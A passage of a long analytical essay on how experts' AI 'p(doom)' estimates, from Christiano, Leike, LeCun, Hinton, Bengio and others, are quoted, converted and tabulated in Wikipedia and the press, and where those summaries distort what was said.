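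"Human extinction" is wrong, though, because Christiano's 20% was for most humans dying. A catastrophe that killed 60% of humanity would count, and it would leave more than three billion people alive. He was partly responsible for the confusion, because when he added up the 46% he labelled the 9% for deaths without a takeover as extinction. He later told a reader that he had been imprecise and had assumed the two probabilities were very similar. Still, the editors applied "extinction" to the whole 20%.

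"As a result of building powerful AI" is also a little too strong. Some of the 9% covers deaths during rapid change soon after powerful AI arrives, and Christiano said he wouldn't describe those deaths as being from AI.

### The 2024 appointment

A year after the podcast, the US government chose Christiano as head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. Wikipedia's row lists him as a former head of research at the institute. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced AI models, particularly for abilities that could threaten national security.

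The dispute that preceded the government's announcement of the appointment doesn't seem to have been about Christiano's p(doom). VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cites two anonymous sources who said that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign because they feared his associations would compromise the institute's objectivity. Those associations were with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. The article includes criticism of the movement's focus on existential risk, but no probability from Christiano. It also quotes Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called him "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

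The 50% figure appeared in news coverage when Christiano's appointment became official. After the Commerce Department named five people to the institute's leadership, SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) had the words "including an AI 'doomer'" in its headline. Its first sentence describes Christiano, before naming him, as a man who once predicted a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity. The article introduces the other four by their jobs.

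SiliconANGLE restored some of the context further down: the year, the podcast setting, the condition about human-level AI and the 10–20% for takeover. But it said the hosts had asked whether "our AI ambitions could end in doom", which makes the 50% look like the direct answer and the 10–20% like an afterthought. It didn't mention the post, which was almost a year old by then.

The 50% was there mainly to justify the word "doomer". Readers learned from it what kind of person the government had hired, but not whether he could test an AI model. It could even count in his favour, since someone who takes the danger seriously has a good reason to test carefully. SiliconANGLE didn't argue the point either way. Neither its report nor VentureBeat's contains any evidence that the number changed a decision, and Christiano got the job.

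### What the correction achieved

"My views on 'doom'" helped correct one commenter, who had thought Christiano's probability of humanity irreversibly ruining its future was closer to 20% than to 50%. The commenter's own figure was 80–90%, so the two disagreed less than the commenter had expected. A reader of the Independent would make the opposite mistake. Repeating "10–20%" would have corrected the newspaper's readers but reinforced the commenter's error, so Christiano needed to give more than one number.

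The breakdown also allowed a more specific comparison between Christiano and other people. In 2025 Buterin told *Doom Debates* that his p(doom) was about 12% and his chance of human extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. Dividing 9 by 12 gives at least a 75% chance of extinction by 2050 if doom happens at all. A LessWrong reader thought this was far too high and cited Christiano's post, where the equivalent figure can't be more than 20/46, or about 43%, and is probably well below that because "most humans" isn't everyone. Christiano's 50% makes him look much more pessimistic than Buterin in a table, even though he was more optimistic about whether doom would mean extinction by the middle of the century.

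The post did little to change the press coverage, probably in part because it gave reporters nothing to retract. Christiano had not withdrawn the 50%, and his 46% roughly confirmed it. He had corrected the meaning of "doom", and an editor who accepted that correction would have needed a different headline, perhaps one about a 50% chance that humanity ruins its future. We therefore can't learn much from this case about how well a written correction works against a false number.

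Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. In a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over the next three, that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He called the estimates all-things-considered, and repeated that they expressed subjective beliefs and didn't come from a model that could produce precise or stable numbers.

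Because these figures cover stated periods, readers can compare them. A constant risk of 4% a year would come to 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, over three years. Christiano's 15% is higher, so he apparently expected the yearly risk to rise. In 2023 he had also given 15% for human-built AI systems taking over, but set no date. A table without the periods would show 15% twice and suggest that nothing had changed, although a 15% risk within three years is much more urgent than one with no date.

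The new numbers got less attention than the old one. Axios's September article on the extinction debate gave percentages for Hinton, Musk, Amodei and Hubinger. It quoted Christiano's expectation that humans would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, but left out both of his figures. At the end of November, Wikipedia's row for him still listed 50% and gave the date of the Independent's article.

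## Ranges, comparisons and refusals recorded as estimates

Unlike Christiano, several people in Wikipedia's table never gave numbers of their own. Jan Leike agreed with a range his interviewer suggested, Yann LeCun and Grady Booch compared doom to other unlikely events, and Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman have rows that aren't based on any number. Editors entered a percentage for each of them because the column is for percentages.

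| Person | What the person said | Row in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | "That's probably the range I would give too" | 10–90% |
| Holden Karnofsky | Not much sympathy for anyone under 10% or over 90% | 10–90% |
| Shane Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | c. 5–50% |
| Yann LeCun | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out | <0.01% |
| Grady Booch | As likely as all the oxygen in his room moving to a corner and suffocating him | c. 0% |
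| Demis Hassabis | "Worth researching really carefully" | >0% |
| Sam Altman | "Big enough to take seriously" | >0% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Higher than 95, in a magazine's account | >95% |

### Leike and the interviewer's range

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment project, which had four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. Soon after the announcement, Leike discussed the project for nearly three hours with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

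Wiblin asked Leike for his p(doom), meaning the probability of "a very bad outcome from AI". Leike said he didn't think the question was really useful, because his answer would depend more on his mood than on "any actual property of the world". He said things could go really well or really badly and people still had a lot of influence over which, so he preferred to ask how much they could improve the outcome. He added that an accurate figure is hard to produce because you would have to imagine all the ways the future might go, decide how likely each one is and add up the probabilities of the bad ones, and he didn't think the result would help anyone.

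Wiblin then said he hadn't spent much time pinning down his own answer, but guessed it was more than 10% and less than 90%. Leike said he would probably give that range too, and went straight back to his reasons for optimism.

Both numbers in Leike's row therefore came from Wiblin. Leike accepted them with a "probably", about a minute after objecting to the question. He might have agreed just as readily to 5–95% or 20–80%. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes both men but leaves out the objection, so the exchange looks like two people comparing estimates.

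The range also doesn't show which way Leike leaned. He told Wiblin that OpenAI's approach to alignment was "pretty likely going to work". One of his reasons was that checking alignment research should be easier than producing it, so people could hand much of the work to AI and still judge the results. Another was that earlier techniques had worked much better on language models than he had hoped.

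His p(doom) still wasn't necessarily low, because he saw other ways for things to go wrong. Somebody else might build unaligned AI, or companies might use perfectly obedient AI to maximise their shareholders' returns while everyone else "fall[s] by the wayside". To use invented numbers, if a good future needs three things to go right, and each has an 80% chance if the ones before it do, the chance of a good future is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Someone could therefore be optimistic about every step and still have a p(doom) of nearly 50%.

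The date on Leike's row, 12 July 2023, is almost certainly wrong. OpenAI announced the project on 5 July, and Wiblin says in the interview that this was two weeks earlier, so they spoke around 19 July. The row's date could be right only if Leike had already given the same range somewhere else. The row cites Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric. Here’s how to calculate your score* (2023), which Wikipedia's reference also dates to 12 July. But a news aggregator dates the article to 7 December 2023, the day after Roose's New York Times piece on the same subject. Since 12/07 can mean either date, somebody probably swapped the day and month in both the reference and Leike's row. The 7 December date in the rows for Booch and Hendrycks is probably right.

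The event being estimated may also have changed. According to the aggregator's summary, Fast Company presents p(doom) as a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a stronger belief that AI is likely to eliminate humankind. Wiblin had asked about a very bad outcome, which is a much broader category. The word "score" also doesn't suit an answer that Leike said would vary with his mood.

### Karnofsky and Legg

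Karnofsky has the same 10–90% range as Leike, but for a different reason. In an August 2022 essay, he considered how people might align transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) if somebody developed it very soon. He called this a "nearcast". It assumes that the technology arrives in a world much like today's, which avoids having to predict what the world will be like decades from now.

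Karnofsky wrote that even this easier version of the question was far from easy. He mainly wanted to emphasise that he didn't have much sympathy for people who were highly confident that AI would, or would not, take over. He explained in brackets that he meant anyone who put the odds under 10% or over 90%.

Unlike Leike, Karnofsky chose these bounds himself, and carefully, but he used them to judge other people's confidence. Someone whose own estimate was 15%, 50% or 85% could have written the same sentence. The bounds also apply only to an AI takeover, and only if transformative AI arrives very soon. That condition could matter a lot, since a world with less time to prepare is presumably in more danger. Wikipedia's editors quote the whole passage in a footnote, but the table cell gives only the range.

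In a later podcast interview, after joining Anthropic, Karnofsky gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if humanity stays reckless. This is closer to a personal estimate and happens to fall in the middle of the range, though "things going well" is not simply the opposite of an AI takeover.

Ranking the figures creates a further problem, because each person can have only one position. The older build of PauseAI's list, which ran from lowest to highest, placed Karnofsky and Leike next to each other, between a survey of AI engineers, whose average Fast Company gives as 40%, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whom Wikipedia has at 70%. A plain 50% would go in about the same place, so the ranking treated "somewhere between 10% and 90%" much like 50%.

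Legg's range comes from his 2011 email interview, but the date in his row is when an editor retrieved the page in 2025. Kruel asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", which he also wrote as P(negative consequences | badly done AI). Both of Legg's numbers are therefore conditional on somebody building AI badly. If there is an even chance of that, and well-made AI is safe, the overall probabilities of extinction are 2.5% and 25%.

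Legg first said that the answer depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually, and that technology would likely play a part. But he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He wrote "I don't know" before giving his two figures for the one-year version.

So Legg's row is missing both a condition and a one-year period. The dash in "5–50%" is also misleading, because it suggests he ruled out figures such as 2% or 60%, which he never did. He said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" to show how little he knew.

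*If Anyone Builds It* does better, because it keeps the time period, the "I don't know" and Kruel's question. But its quotation starts at "within a year", which cuts the remark about definitions and the contrast with a million years. Readers can't tell that the question didn't include a time period and Legg had to choose one.

Legg was more confident about how AI compared with other dangers. He told Kruel that AI was his number one risk for this century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. Someone can think one event is more likely than another without knowing how likely either is. So a comparison can be a good answer from someone who doesn't trust any numerical estimate, as long as nobody converts it into a number.

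### An asteroid and a room full of oxygen

LeCun's row has "<0.01%", with a footnote that reads "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". To turn that comparison into a percentage, somebody had to choose a probability for the asteroid and a time period for it to cover.

A rough calculation gives about a hundredth of the table's 0.01%. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hit about 66 million years ago. If one of that size hits about every 100 million years, the chance of an impact in any given century is about one in a million, or 0.0001%. The table's figure would be about right for the next 10,000 years, or for this century if a smaller, more common asteroid could kill everyone.

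The row is true, since anything less likely than one in a million is also less likely than one in ten thousand. But readers can't tell where the limit came from or how much lower LeCun would put the probability.

It is unclear who first supplied the 0.01% figure. Wikipedia cites a TechRadar article from 7 April 2024 for it. PauseAI's list was already online by 12 March, when Yampolskiy linked to it on X, and the older build of the list has "(less likely than an asteroid)" beside LeCun's name. PauseAI could have converted that comparison into a percentage, and TechRadar could have copied it. But that build is undated, and both could have taken the figure from elsewhere.

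Scribner reports that in 2026 LeCun called any guess a wild one, but said that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This sets a much weaker limit than the asteroid comparison, because most people who think about these risks consider a nuclear war far more likely than a giant impact. Someone who put the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 1% could fairly call 0.1% "a lot less likely", and 0.1% is more than ten times any figure allowed by LeCun's row.

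Both comparisons can be true, so LeCun hasn't necessarily changed his mind. But only the older one supports a figure as low as the one in the table, and someone who thinks every guess is wild might not want a percentage with two decimal places beside his name. Scribner avoided the problem by printing LeCun's comparison in words, in a list that gives percentages for Yampolskiy, Musk and Amodei. At the end of November, LeCun's row on Wikipedia still had "<0.01%" and the date of the TechRadar article.

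Booch's comparison is the one that anybody can actually calculate. He equated p(doom) with the chance of all the oxygen in his room spontaneously moving to a corner and suffocating him. A small room contains around 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. Each is as likely to be in one half of the room as in the other, so the chance of finding them all in a particular half is

(1/2) multiplied by itself 10²⁶ times ≈ 10^(−3 × 10²⁵).

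Written as a decimal, this has about 3 × 10²⁵ zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit. A corner is smaller than half a room, so the true chance is even lower, and "c. 0%" is a fair rounding.

Booch was obviously joking. Taken literally, his remark would make him by far the most confident person in the table, ahead even of Yampolskiy, whose 99.999999% leaves humanity a one in 100 million chance. Booch presumably meant that he found the whole idea silly. Although his remark was the least serious of the eight, "c. 0%" may be the most faithful conversion because it conveys that view.

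### More than nothing

The entries for Hassabis and Altman, by contrast, understate what the two men said. Hassabis's row cites a podcast from February 2024, and Altman's cites a video interview from October 2025. Both rows list ">0%", with a short quotation in a footnote.

"More than 0%" rules out only the claim that doom is impossible, since it covers both a one in a trillion chance and a 99% chance. Hardly anyone would call a one in a trillion chance "big enough to take seriously", so Altman's words exclude far more than the estimate recorded for him. They still don't imply a specific number, because people take different risks seriously. An engineer would worry about a 0.1% chance of a bridge collapsing, while a gambler might ignore a 10% chance of losing a bet.

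Readers may also take ">0%" to mean "barely above zero", especially in a table that lists Andreessen at 0%. The heads of two of the most important AI companies would then seem about as unworried as the sceptics. Altman, at least, has since made remarks that don't fit this reading. Scribner quotes him telling Axios in September 2026 that AI models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities, and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

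Journalists also use this kind of wording. Scribner begins with AI researchers acknowledging a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity in the next decade. The phrase was accurate, but it left out the figure that had alarmed people. One of the Anthropic researchers in the news that week had said more than 10%.

Leike openly objected to the question, yet he has a range in the table while Hassabis and Altman have ">0%". The difference may reflect the interviewers more than the three men's beliefs. If Wiblin had moved on after the objection, editors would have had no numbers to enter, and Leike might now have ">0%" too.

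### Yudkowsky's 95 and Hinton's 99.999

Yudkowsky's row is the only one of the eight that seems to start from a single figure the person gave. Fast Company reported that he "says his number is higher than 95", and Wikipedia's editors entered ">95%" without a date. The row doesn't link to anything Yudkowsky wrote or said, so readers can't see what he was asked or whether he attached any conditions. In May 2026, PauseAI ranked him second, below Yampolskiy and just above a comparison with ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette.

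People can exaggerate a bound like this. In a 2024 video, Geoffrey Hinton put Yudkowsky's confidence at "99.999" percent. If Anyone Builds It, the website for the book Yudkowsky co-wrote, quotes a later part of the video and corrects the figure in a footnote, adding that five nines would be "an insane degree of confidence".

Although both figures round to "nearly certain", a 95% chance of doom leaves humanity a one in 20 chance of avoiding it, while 99.999% leaves one in 100,000, which is 5,000 times smaller. Someone at 95% might think a good plan was still worth a lot of effort, while someone at 99.999% would think almost nothing was.

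Anyone who checked Hinton's figure of 99.999% against Wikipedia's figure of more than 95% would find no conflict. The footnote gives the upper limit that the row lacks, but not Yudkowsky's actual number. The site doesn't include him in its collection of experts' estimates, and he has argued against using p(doom) at all.

The same page gives one reason why even an exact number would be incomplete. A person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, or that it could but won't. If Anyone Builds It expresses concern that people who mistake the second view for the first will give up on preventing a disaster they could have avoided. Leike similarly told Wiblin that humans have "a lot of causal ownership" over which path they take. His conclusion was more hopeful, but in both cases the probability depends partly on what people do after hearing it.

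### What a range can still tell you

A reasonable defence of these rows is that a range or a bound shows which extremes the speaker rejects, and sometimes that is all a reader needs.

Wiblin defended his own range of 10% to 90% on 80,000 Hours. He said that a p(doom) above 10% makes it incredibly important to lower the risk, and one below 90% means there is still hope. Any figure in between would lead him to do much the same things each day, so he was happy not to narrow the range. Other people can apply the same test by working out the values of p(doom) at which they would change what they do, and checking whether any fall inside their range. If none do, a more exact figure won't help them.

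This works only if the whole range falls on one side of the reader's own threshold. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI. A reader who agrees needs only Leike's lower limit of 10%. But a reader who would support a shutdown only above 50% cannot decide from "10–90%" alone.

A wide range can also rule out more than it seems to. Nine people in Wikipedia's table have figures entirely outside 10–90%. Andreessen, Booch, LeCun, 15, the streamer Destiny and the journalist Casey Newton are below it, and Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy are above it. If all the figures were about the same event, someone who said "10–90%" would disagree with almost a quarter of the 39 people listed. Someone who said "more than 0%" would disagree with Andreessen and perhaps Booch.

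The defence works best for Karnofsky, who chose his limits to reject both extremes. It also works fairly well for LeCun, who plainly meant to reject any figure that would worry people, whatever the exact limit. It is weaker for Leike, who accepted somebody else's limits in passing. It fails for Legg because he gave no limits.

Deleting the doubtful rows would create a different problem, because the table would contain only people willing to give a number. It would leave out Hassabis and Altman, whose companies build some of the most powerful AI systems. Leike's reluctance was also informative, because he led one of the largest efforts to prevent the outcome being estimated and thought the number would mostly reflect his mood.

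It would be better to print what these people said. Leike's cell could read "Declined to estimate; agreed with interviewer's 10–90%", and LeCun's could read "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". Wikipedia's format already allows words in these cells, as in Hinton's.

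## Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton is the only person in Wikipedia's table with two separate estimates in one cell, 10–20% and more than 50%. He gave both in one answer in June 2024 and has since repeated the lower one to broadcasters and newspapers, often adding that it is a guess. Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for it. He left Google in 2023 and began warning the public about AI.

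| Date | Where | What Hinton said | Event and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | Between "naught percent and 100 percent" | AI wiping out humanity, no period |
| 2023 | After leaving Google | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences for humanity, no period |
| By November 2024 | Quoted by PauseAI | "Kinda 50-50" | Good outcomes for humanity, no period |
| June 2024 | Q&A with METR | More than 50%, or 10–20% counting others' views | Existential threat, no period |
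| December 2024 | Reported by the Guardian | 10–20% | Human extinction within 30 years |
| Spring 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI taking over, no period |
| June 2025 | *The Diary of a CEO* | 10–20% | AI wiping us out, no period |
| 28 December 2025 | CNN | 10–20% | AI eventually taking over the world |
| 12 August 2026 | CNN | 10–20% | P(doom), in Axios's account |
| 9 September 2026 | BBC Newsnight | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI killing all humans within a decade |
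| September 2026 | NDTV | 10–20% | Catastrophic harm, no period |
| October 2026 | Reported by the Guardian | 10–20% | Human extinction in the coming decades |
| November 2026 | Channel 4 News | A "significant chance" | Superintelligent AI turning against humanity |

### From a refusal to 10%

Hinton at first declined to give a number. The LessWrong post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* has a transcript of his March 2023 CBS interview, in which the interviewer asked whether they could put a number on the chances of AI wiping out humanity. Hinton laughed, said it was between 0 and 100 percent, and added that it was "not inconceivable" and "That's all I'll say". The person who posted the transcript didn't think the quote was very strong evidence of what Hinton believed.

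According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese article about a later interview, Hinton first spoke in 2023 of a roughly 10% chance of catastrophic consequences. PauseAI's older list described his figure more narrowly, as the chance of extinction within 30 years if AI went unregulated. If both descriptions go back to the same remark, the article's version is missing the 30-year period and the condition that AI goes unregulated.

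The "kinda 50-50" comes from a note on PauseAI's current list, which also mentions the earlier 10%. Hinton was talking about the chance of a good outcome, and a future can fail to be good without killing anyone, so the two figures don't necessarily show a fivefold increase in his estimate of extinction risk. In November 2026 he told the Guardian that failing to manage the risks of AI could mean a huge gap between rich and poor, mass unemployment and a broken society, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian report, *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. Someone who expects that sort of thing could put good outcomes at 50% and extinction at 10% at the same time.

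### What he told METR

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, posted its Q&A with Hinton on YouTube on 27 June 2024. About 38 minutes in, Hinton said he thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't normally give that figure "because there are other people who think it's less." He thought the plausible number should take into account "the opinions of everybody I know", and he put that at "sort of 10 to 20%". He added that we have a good chance of surviving but had better think very hard about how.

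The higher figure is Hinton's independent impression and the lower one is his all-things-considered estimate, though both labels come from Wikipedia's editors, not Hinton. He prefers the lower figure for a respectable reason. When able people who know the subject disagree with you, some of them have probably noticed something you missed. Those who disagree with Hinton include LeCun, his former postdoctoral researcher, who later shared the Turing Award with him.

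Hinton moved a long way towards his colleagues. Suppose his own figure was 50%, the people he knows averaged 5%, and he settled on 15%, the middle of his range. If he was taking a weighted average, the weight *w* on his own view satisfies

50*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 15,

so *w* is about 0.22. He would be trusting his own reading of the evidence a little over a fifth, and everybody else's nearly four fifths. The 5% is an assumption, though it matches the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. A more worried set of acquaintances would leave even less weight for his own view.

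Neither number has a time period, and the event is vague too. *If Anyone Builds It* adds the words "of the existential threat" in square brackets because Hinton said only "the risk" in that sentence. Readers have to infer the event from the surrounding conversation.

### One range for several events

Since then the range has hardly changed, but it has been attached to very different events. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that Hinton had "shortened the odds" of AI wiping out humanity over the next three decades, from 10% to between 10% and 20%. But he had given METR the same range six months earlier, along with a much higher personal figure.

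Hinton gave the same range for AI taking over on CBS in the spring of 2025, and for AI wiping us out on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that June. He gave it for a takeover again on CNN's *State of the Union*, in an interview that Fortune (2025) dates to 28 December. A summary in Sozai's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns* describes that event as AI eventually taking over the world. A takeover that leaves people alive counts in the CBS and CNN versions but not in the podcast version, so the takeover figure should be higher unless Hinton thinks a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

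The difference in time periods is a bigger problem. If the risk is the same in every decade, a 10–20% chance of extinction over 30 years comes to about 3.5–7% per decade. On Newsnight in September 2026, Hinton accepted 10% for a single decade, which at a constant rate would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over 30 years. He may think the danger is concentrated in the next ten years, or the events of 2026 may have worried him. But he didn't tell viewers that he had revised his estimate, and he hadn't proposed either the decade or the 10% himself.

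Both numbers came from the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, who asked Hinton about a claim by an Anthropic researcher. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* has the fullest account of the exchange. Derbyshire asked whether he thought the chance of AI killing everyone, perhaps in the next ten years, was above 10%. He replied that this was very hard to estimate, because people have never made anything that might soon outsmart them. He thought it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", he said, but "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

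Derbyshire then told Hinton he had just said 10% didn't seem an unreasonable estimate. "Yes", Hinton replied. "Wow... oh my God", she said. Newsnight's post on X quotes only this part and omits the sentence about nobody knowing. The post appears in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), whose headline attributes the quoted words to Hinton, although they are closer to Derbyshire's summary than to what he said.

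Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, says there is a 0% chance that AI destroys the world by 2030. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* compares this with Hinton's 10–20% for catastrophic harm, but gives no deadline for Hinton's range. A 15% risk spread evenly over 30 years would be about 2% over the four years to 2030. The two men disagree, but by much less than their figures suggest.

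### "Just a wild guess"

Hinton openly says that his number is a guess. On CBS in 2025, he said in a single sentence, which TechSpot quotes in full, that there was a 10 to 20% chance that AI would take over, "but that's just a wild guess". On *The Diary of a CEO*, in a transcript published by The Singju Post, he placed himself between LeCun, who expects people to stay in control, and Yudkowsky, who expects AI to wipe us out, but said "I don't know where to estimate it in between". He said he often gave 10 to 20%, but that was "just gut". In September 2026, he told NDTV that the range was a "gut feeling".

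Hinton's broadest disclaimer covers other people's figures as well as his own. He told CNN on 12 August 2026 that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess" and is only giving you their gut feeling. Scribner quotes this in full directly below the 10–20% figure, so Axios's readers got the number and the warning together. One of Scribner's two links to the CNN transcript ends in a tag that ChatGPT adds to links, so somebody probably found the page with a chatbot. That doesn't make the quotation wrong, but it means the quote chain may include a step that readers wouldn't normally see.

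The word "gut" doesn't fit well with what Hinton told METR, which was that he reached 10–20% by adjusting his own view towards his colleagues'. If a gut feeling is a person's own instinctive judgement, then his is above 50%. He probably means only that he didn't calculate the range, but anyone who hears "just gut" on a podcast will naturally take 10–20% for his personal view.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the Newsnight remark and its caveat, then asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasters, defines an outcome, sets a deadline and waits. This approach is little use when the outcome is the death of all humans. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI forecasters also estimate the chances of smaller disasters, which people can check.

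Those forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Extinction would require far more deaths and is therefore less likely, yet Hinton's figure for extinction over a similar period is at least twice as high. Nobody knows whether the AI forecasters are accurate on such questions, so their estimate doesn't refute his, but it shows that a method with defined events and deadlines can produce a very different answer.

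### Musk agrees with Hinton, and Hinton with Musk

Some of Hinton's influence on other people's figures is easy to see. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Elon Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. At that point, three months before the METR session, Hinton's best-known figure was still 10%. Either Hinton had already started to mention 20%, or Musk added it himself.

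A year later, when Hinton gave his 10–20% on CBS, he said he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk". Musk had originally cited Hinton, and Hinton's range was already a blend of his acquaintances' opinions, but a viewer could easily have mistaken the two figures for independent estimates. Anyone who averages the two rows counts some of the same opinions more than once.

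Musk and Hinton may be estimating the odds of different events, since Musk was talking about the end of humanity and Hinton about AI taking over. Musk reportedly doesn't count a loss of control as doom if people survive it, so his estimate would exclude some of the futures in Hinton's 10–20%.

Musk's range has also changed as others have cited it. Scribner gives "around 20%", and Wikipedia gives "c. 10–30%" with no date. Both may be based on other things Musk has said, but neither mentions Hinton, so readers can't tell that Musk drew on Hinton's number.

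### Which number people cite

Wikipedia's row is the best short version of Hinton's position because it labels both estimates and links to the moment in the METR video where he gives them. It leaves out his reason for preferring the lower figure, but a reader who follows the link can hear it within a minute.

*If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the sentence about more than 50%, which it accurately introduces as Hinton speaking on his personal estimates. The quotation stops just before he says that he doesn't give that number, and why, so readers don't see the figure he chose to put forward instead.

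Most news reports give only Hinton's public figure. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* opens with his 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades, with no hedge and no mention of a higher personal figure. It then puts the title question to five experts, three of whom said no. The opening is a fair summary of what Hinton says in public, but readers would probably take the range more seriously, or at least differently, if they knew he had lowered it out of respect for people who disagree with him.

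PauseAI's note uses neither half of the METR answer. In May 2026, PauseAI ranked Hinton below Christiano, whom Wikipedia lists at 50%, and above a single pull of Russian roulette, at about 17%. Neither "50-50" nor 10% fits that position, but their midpoint, 30%, does. PauseAI may therefore have averaged the two figures, although one came from a remark about good outcomes and the other from a remark about catastrophe.

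The oddest treatment is in 凤凰网, whose headline describes Hinton as hitting back at Huang with a 10% to 20% probability that AI makes humans extinct. In the interview, Hinton's answer to Huang was that he wasn't predicting anything.

### Has he disowned it?

That answer was a response to Huang, who had complained on *The Ezra Klein Show* that Hinton's predictions were all wrong and that the 10–20% had no basis in science or research. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", Huang said, as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). Hinton has been wrong before. In a conversation summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he admitted that in 2016 he had expected AI to take over most of radiologists' work in five years, and that his timing was out by a factor of about three.

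Hinton replied through the Guardian that he was only trying to convey that something very serious might really happen. In the Bengali newspaper Ajker Patrika's report of the interview, he says you wouldn't get on a bus if someone told you it had a 10% chance of crashing. In the Chinese version, the example is a car that might overturn. He said the purpose of giving numbers is to show that the risk is serious, even though we don't know how serious.

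This goes further than "wild guess" because it explains what the number is for. A forecaster's figure should change when the event or the period changes, but Hinton has given 10–20% for extinction, takeover and catastrophic harm. That makes sense if he uses the number to get people to take the danger seriously, since 10–20% works equally well for all three. In the same month, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). Since his own reading of the evidence also gives more than 50%, "Hinton estimates 10–20%" means little. On this view, he disowned the number but kept using it as a figure of speech.

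But a guess can still reflect what somebody believes. A friend who says "maybe 2,000, I'm guessing" about the size of a concert crowd is warning you not to trust the number much, but she would still be surprised to learn that the answer was 50. Hinton would evidently be surprised by 1%, which he called very foolish. He has told CNN that Huang's confidence is misplaced, because nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed. That argument undermines Huang's 0% at least as much as Hinton's 10–20%.

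The bus example also works only if the number is roughly right. People board buses every day knowing there is a small chance of a crash, and they would still do so if that chance were one in a million. Hinton's warning depends on the true risk being nearer to one in ten than to one in a million, so he has to stand by the rough size of the number to keep the warning.

The second case is stronger. Hinton could have gone back to "That's all I'll say" many times, but for more than two years he has mostly chosen to repeat the range. He no longer claims that it is scientific or precise. Writers can fairly cite him for the view that the risk is far too high to ignore, but not for a finding that it is 15% rather than 5% or 30%. A writer who wants Hinton's personal judgement should use the figure above 50% and give its date, because he doesn't seem to have repeated it in public since.

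In November 2026 Hinton again described the risk in words rather than numbers. He told the Guardian that he didn't consider himself a doomer and that AI could still lead to a wonderful future. On 20 November Channel 4 News published Kennedy's interview with him, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026). According to 24 Chasa's Bulgarian report on the interview, *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, Hinton sees a "significant chance" that a superintelligent AI turns against humanity. The report gives no percentage.

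## Yoshua Bengio's 20% and Dario Amodei's 10–25%

Hinton calls his 10–20% a gut feeling, but some figures given in interviews are more considered. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, seems to have calculated his 20%. Dario Amodei has given roughly the same range, 10–25%, for three years.

### Bengio's calculation

In July 2023 Bengio told Australia's ABC News, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." The "around, like" sounds improvised, but "I got" is how people report the answer to a sum. ABC listed two of his inputs. He saw a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a chance of more than 50% that AI, or people using it, would turn it against humanity at scale. If the second figure assumes that human-level AI exists, multiplying the two gives

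0.5 × (more than 0.5) = more than 0.25.

That puts the risk above 25%, yet Bengio said about 20%. The likeliest explanation is that ABC left out an input. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), dated three weeks before ABC's article, Bengio had explained how he would work out such a number. Instead of predicting a catastrophe directly, Bengio suggested, experts should estimate the chances of four better-defined statements:

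- **A:** Within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
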